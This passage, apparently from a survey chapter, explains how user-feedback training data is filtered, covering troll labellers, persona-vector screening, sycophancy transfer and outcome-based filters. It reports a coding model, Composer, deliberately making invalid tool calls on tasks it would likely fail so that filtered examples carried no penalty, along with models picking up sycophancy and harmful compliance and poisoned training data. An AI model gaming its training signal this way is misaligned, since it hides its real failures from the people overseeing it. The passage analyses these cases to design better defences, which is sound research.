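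Jin and colleagues removed WildChat's Midjourney template by its opening words. Their other rules applied to languages, users and whole conversations.

| What they kept | Reason | What else the rule discards |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | Data quality and relevance | Every other language |
| Users with at least three conversations | Enough history to summarise the user's preferences | Occasional users |
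| Users with at most 100 conversations | More than 100 often means a program | The most active people |
| Conversations of at most ten turns | Focus on one task | Long struggles to fix a bad answer |
| Users who give meaningful feedback, as judged by a language model | Something to learn from | People who are satisfied and say nothing |

The minimum of three conversations favours heavy users. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, each light user had one conversation and each heavy user had ten, so this rule would leave only the ten heavy users. The maximum of 100 works against a program that keeps one address, but much of WildChat's burst traffic came from many addresses. The ten-turn limit probably removes many of the model's worst failures, since users late in a conversation are mostly retrying a request that the model hasn't yet met.

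### Quality scores

Jin and colleagues then filtered their preference pairs, each an original answer and a rewrite that used the user's feedback. They scored both answers with a reward model and discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original. They also required the original to be at least 1,878 long (presumably in characters) and to score at least −1, and the rewrite to score at most 1 point higher. They reasoned that unclear requests tend to produce short answers, and that a wide gap in scores often means the request has several possible readings.

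These thresholds also discard useful training examples. If a wrong answer to a factual question is only one sentence long, the length rule removes the user's correction. The limit on the gap removes the corrections that improved an answer most. If the reward model scores polished style above substance, as the AI judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' work did, it may also reject a plainer but correct rewrite.

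The filter still increased training gains from about 3 points to roughly 20. The researchers removed all the thresholds together, so the comparison doesn't show which ones mattered.

Much of the gain may come from the reward model's preferences rather than user feedback. The starting model beat ChatGPT's original answers in 32.5% of comparisons, and training on rewrites made without the feedback produced about 70% of the improvement that feedback-guided rewrites did.

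### Users who give false feedback

A user who gets eight labels out of ten wrong is probably a troll, though a single wrong label may be a mistake. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a user's record helps to identify bad examples. They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users. Half the users were honest "helpers", who labelled ordinary messages correctly, and the other half were trolls, all of the same kind.

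| Kind of troll | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master | Difficult, safe and unsafe | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight | Difficult, unsafe only | Always "safe" |

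Crowdworkers wrote the messages and made the difficult ones hard to classify, for example by being hostile without swearing. Each experiment used only 200 training messages, about ten per user.

All the filters first split the data into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other parts. The per-example method removes each example whose label disagrees with the prediction. The per-user method removes all examples from any user whose share of disagreements exceeds a threshold. The combined method removes users above a threshold, then removes the disagreeing examples of the remaining users.

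A softer method, called PURR, gives each example x the score

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the same user's other examples)

where f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the other examples, and α sets the balance between them. PURR removes examples that score below a threshold. Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5, and the model gives a label a probability of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the example stays. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.45 and the example goes. With α = 1 only the example itself counts. (The paper's text says α = 0, which contradicts its formula.)

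The table gives the classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. For the last column, the researchers used their knowledge of the trolls to remove all the bad examples.

| Trolls in the data | No filter | Per example | Per user | Combined | PURR | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
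| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined method closed most of the gap to a perfect filter against ordinary trolls. Removing whole users was less effective than removing single examples, partly because even these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly. The combined method was also wasteful, since only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples.

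All four filters made the gaslight case worse. No helper had posted difficult unsafe text, so nothing in the data contradicted the trolls' labels. The checking model probably learned from the trolls that hostile text without swear words is safe, so its predictions matched their labels. The per-example method found only 12% of the trolls' examples, and 71% of what it removed was honest. The per-user method removed 63% of the trolls' examples and no honest ones, yet had the highest error, which Ju and colleagues don't explain. A user who gives a thumbs-up to harmful answers and never rates anything else would produce similar data.

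Filtering out users who disagree with the model can also remove sincere ones. Suppose a company removes users who disagree with its model on more than 40% of their ratings. An honest user who disagrees 10% of the time has a 0.2% chance of removal after ten ratings, but a 19% chance after two, because one disagreement is then enough. An honest user with unusual preferences who disagrees half the time has a 62% chance of removal after ten ratings. Requiring a minimum number of ratings before removal would protect light users, but an attacker could keep each account below the minimum by spreading ratings over many accounts.

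Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on the public's conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. The users hadn't labelled anything, so an existing safety classifier supplied the scores. PURR identified bad messages more accurately than scoring each message alone, at several values of α. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot on the remaining messages, and they left open whether a filter's errors would grow over repeated updates.

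Meta trained a later version, BlenderBot 3x, on users' feedback. In 2025, Han and colleagues built a reward model from Love reactions and kept adversarial examples to avoid introducing new biases. Much of the newer research on filtering focuses on what an example would teach the model rather than who sent it.

### Screening for unwanted traits

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using these vectors to find training data that would shift a model's character. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score for an example with request x and training answer y as

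vᵀ [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

In this formula, v is the persona vector, a stands for the activations, and y′ is the answer the model would give on its own. The score measures how much more of the trait the training answer has than the model's own answer. If the training answer measures 3.0 on the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer measures 2.8, the score is 0.2 and the example should change the model little. If they measure 1.5 and 0.1, the score is 1.4. A faster version leaves out y′ and would wrongly rank the first example as the greater risk.

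Kowal and colleagues tested the persona score and its faster version on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how "evil" its answers were. Both versions worked well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, but the faster one sometimes failed completely on mathematics solutions with planted mistakes. Influence functions worked better when the examples differed from the test questions, but they took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the persona score and 57 for its faster version.

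The score has no natural threshold, so someone has to decide how much data to remove. On OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, the researchers kept only the safest 5% according to the faster version. The resulting model followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and its evil score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But a general benchmark may not measure what the model would have learned about rare requests from the other 95%. A story with a convincing villain could also score high for evil and be removed.

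*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, starts from a behaviour that has already appeared. DPO training had made the open model OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers found the direction in which the model's activations differed between the new answers and the old refusals. They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers aligned with that direction.

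Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. Removing everything written by four of the 20 models that had produced the data worked best, cutting harmful answers by 84%. As with trolls, the source of an example helped identify harmful data. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for an AI judge. The filter still depends on a judgment about what counts as harmful, since the highest-ranked pairs included a request for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, which some companies might allow.

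Such filters work best when a limited set of examples carries the trait. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%. Removing the 6,000 that a simple classifier of activations ranked highest lowered it to 2.7%, and removing the 6,000 that an AI judge chose lowered it to zero.

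The same filters mostly failed on habits that OLMo 3 7B picked up from ordinary fine-tuning data, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples most likely to cause a habit was generally no better than removing 10% at random, except for refusal. Even deleting the bold markup from every training answer didn't make the model use bold less often. Training on coding problems alone brought out all the habits except refusal, though some more weakly.

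Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already taught the model how a chatbot behaves, and that almost any chat data brings out the whole set of habits. They trained only a small set of added weights on a 1% sample of the data, so a full training run might give different results. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, traced many unintended behaviours, in both open and frontier models, to identifiable features of the data. But if a habit has become part of the default persona, as mentioning goblins may have in ChatGPT, removing the words from new training data may not be enough to stop it.

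A trait can also come from a faint pattern across a whole dataset. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after. Only 11 of the 260,000 preference pairs contained a factual correction by the user, and the model didn't wrongly give in to any of them. Removing 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's method didn't reduce the sycophancy.

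The explanation seems to be which model wrote each answer. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen3 model had written the preferred answer and a small one the rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on only these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. A company could create a similar pattern by pairing old answers that users complained about with new answers from another model. Jin and colleagues largely avoided this by replacing WildChat's ChatGPT answers with answers from the same Llama model that later wrote the rewrites.

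No single pair reveals such a pattern, so a company has to test the dataset as a whole. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) previews what training would do by summarising the activations a dataset produces and adding that summary to the untrained model's activations while the model answers test questions.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model inspect the training data and score how strongly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple formula combined this score with other information, such as how often each kind of failure had occurred in earlier training runs. Given one case where training caused a failure and one where it didn't, the forecast gave the first a higher risk 80% of the time. The best language model that predicted the outcome directly did so 65% of the time.

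They also used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations that had already passed OpenAI's content moderation. On multiple-choice tests, all four models trained on the filtered data misbehaved less than models trained on all of it. But the results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of conversations at random, and in open-ended conversations the benefit was within the margin of error.

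Intervening in the model that generates the data is also only a partial remedy. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), blocking the components that wrote a hidden trait into a model's output halved the trait's transfer to another model.

### Filtering on the outcome

Filters that depend on how the model's own attempt went can do particular harm, because the model can learn to influence what they remove. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward.

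The policy gradient shows why. Let k be 1 if the filter keeps an example and 0 if it doesn't. Training then follows the average of

k × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

so filtering has the same effect as replacing the reward R with k × R. If k depends only on the request s, the filter changes which requests the model learns from, but not which action pays best on each of them. If k depends on what the model did, it can change the best action. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. A real attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0.

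The filter also introduces selection bias, making Composer look more successful than it is. Suppose Composer succeeds at 20 of 100 difficult tasks and makes broken calls on 60 of the other 80. Filtering out those 60 leaves 20 successes and 20 failures, so the company calculates a success rate of 50%, although users got a working result only 20% of the time.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Giving them a reduced weight would have solved only part of it. If a broken call counts as a failure with weight w, it earns −w, while a real attempt with a chance p of success earns 2p − 1. Breaking the call then pays whenever

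p < (1 − w)/2

The filter sets w to 0, so a broken call benefits the model on any task where its chance of success is below 50%. With half weight, that threshold falls to 25%, and with full weight, a broken call never benefits the model. A company can still safely discard examples for reasons the model can't affect, such as a power failure in a data centre.

A judge that removes harmful conversations is also an outcome filter. In the booking experiment of Williams and colleagues, the model learned a kind of harm that the judge often missed. The abstaining judge in Kongsilp's experiments kept out most false lessons but left the model with about two lessons a day.

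### When the missing data is the problem

Han and colleagues used a lightweight safety classifier to filter out the examples that biased P[Love] against justified refusals, but this barely helped. A likely reason is that users rarely give a heart to a refusal, and a filter can't add the missing examples. If the million training examples included 9,000 refusals without a heart and 50 with one, the reward model would learn that a refusal has a 0.6% chance of a heart, compared with 10% for the average answer. Removing half the refusals without a heart would raise this only to 1.1%. To reach 10%, the filter would have to remove 95% of them, leaving the reward model just 500 refusals to learn from. A separate safety reward avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on which answers users love.

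### Removing suspicious users or reducing their weight

Reducing the weight of suspicious users' votes can work better than removing them. Suppose 1,000 people each have one vote on how long answers should be, and a filter flags 100 of them. The other 900 want 100 words. Of the flagged users, 50 are trolls who ask for 1,000 words, and 50 are honest people who need 500. The average across all 950 honest users is 121 words.

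| Treatment of flagged users | Learned answer length |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 165 words |
| Weight of 0.3 | 121 words |
| Removal | 100 words |

The weight of 0.3 works only for this mix of trolls and honest users. If all 100 were trolls, removal would be right. Removal is also safer against planted examples of insecure code, because reducing their weight leaves them all in the data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share. To choose between removing examples and reducing their weight, a company can have people review a random sample of what its filter flags. The reviewers would also see which rare but valid cases the filter would have discarded.
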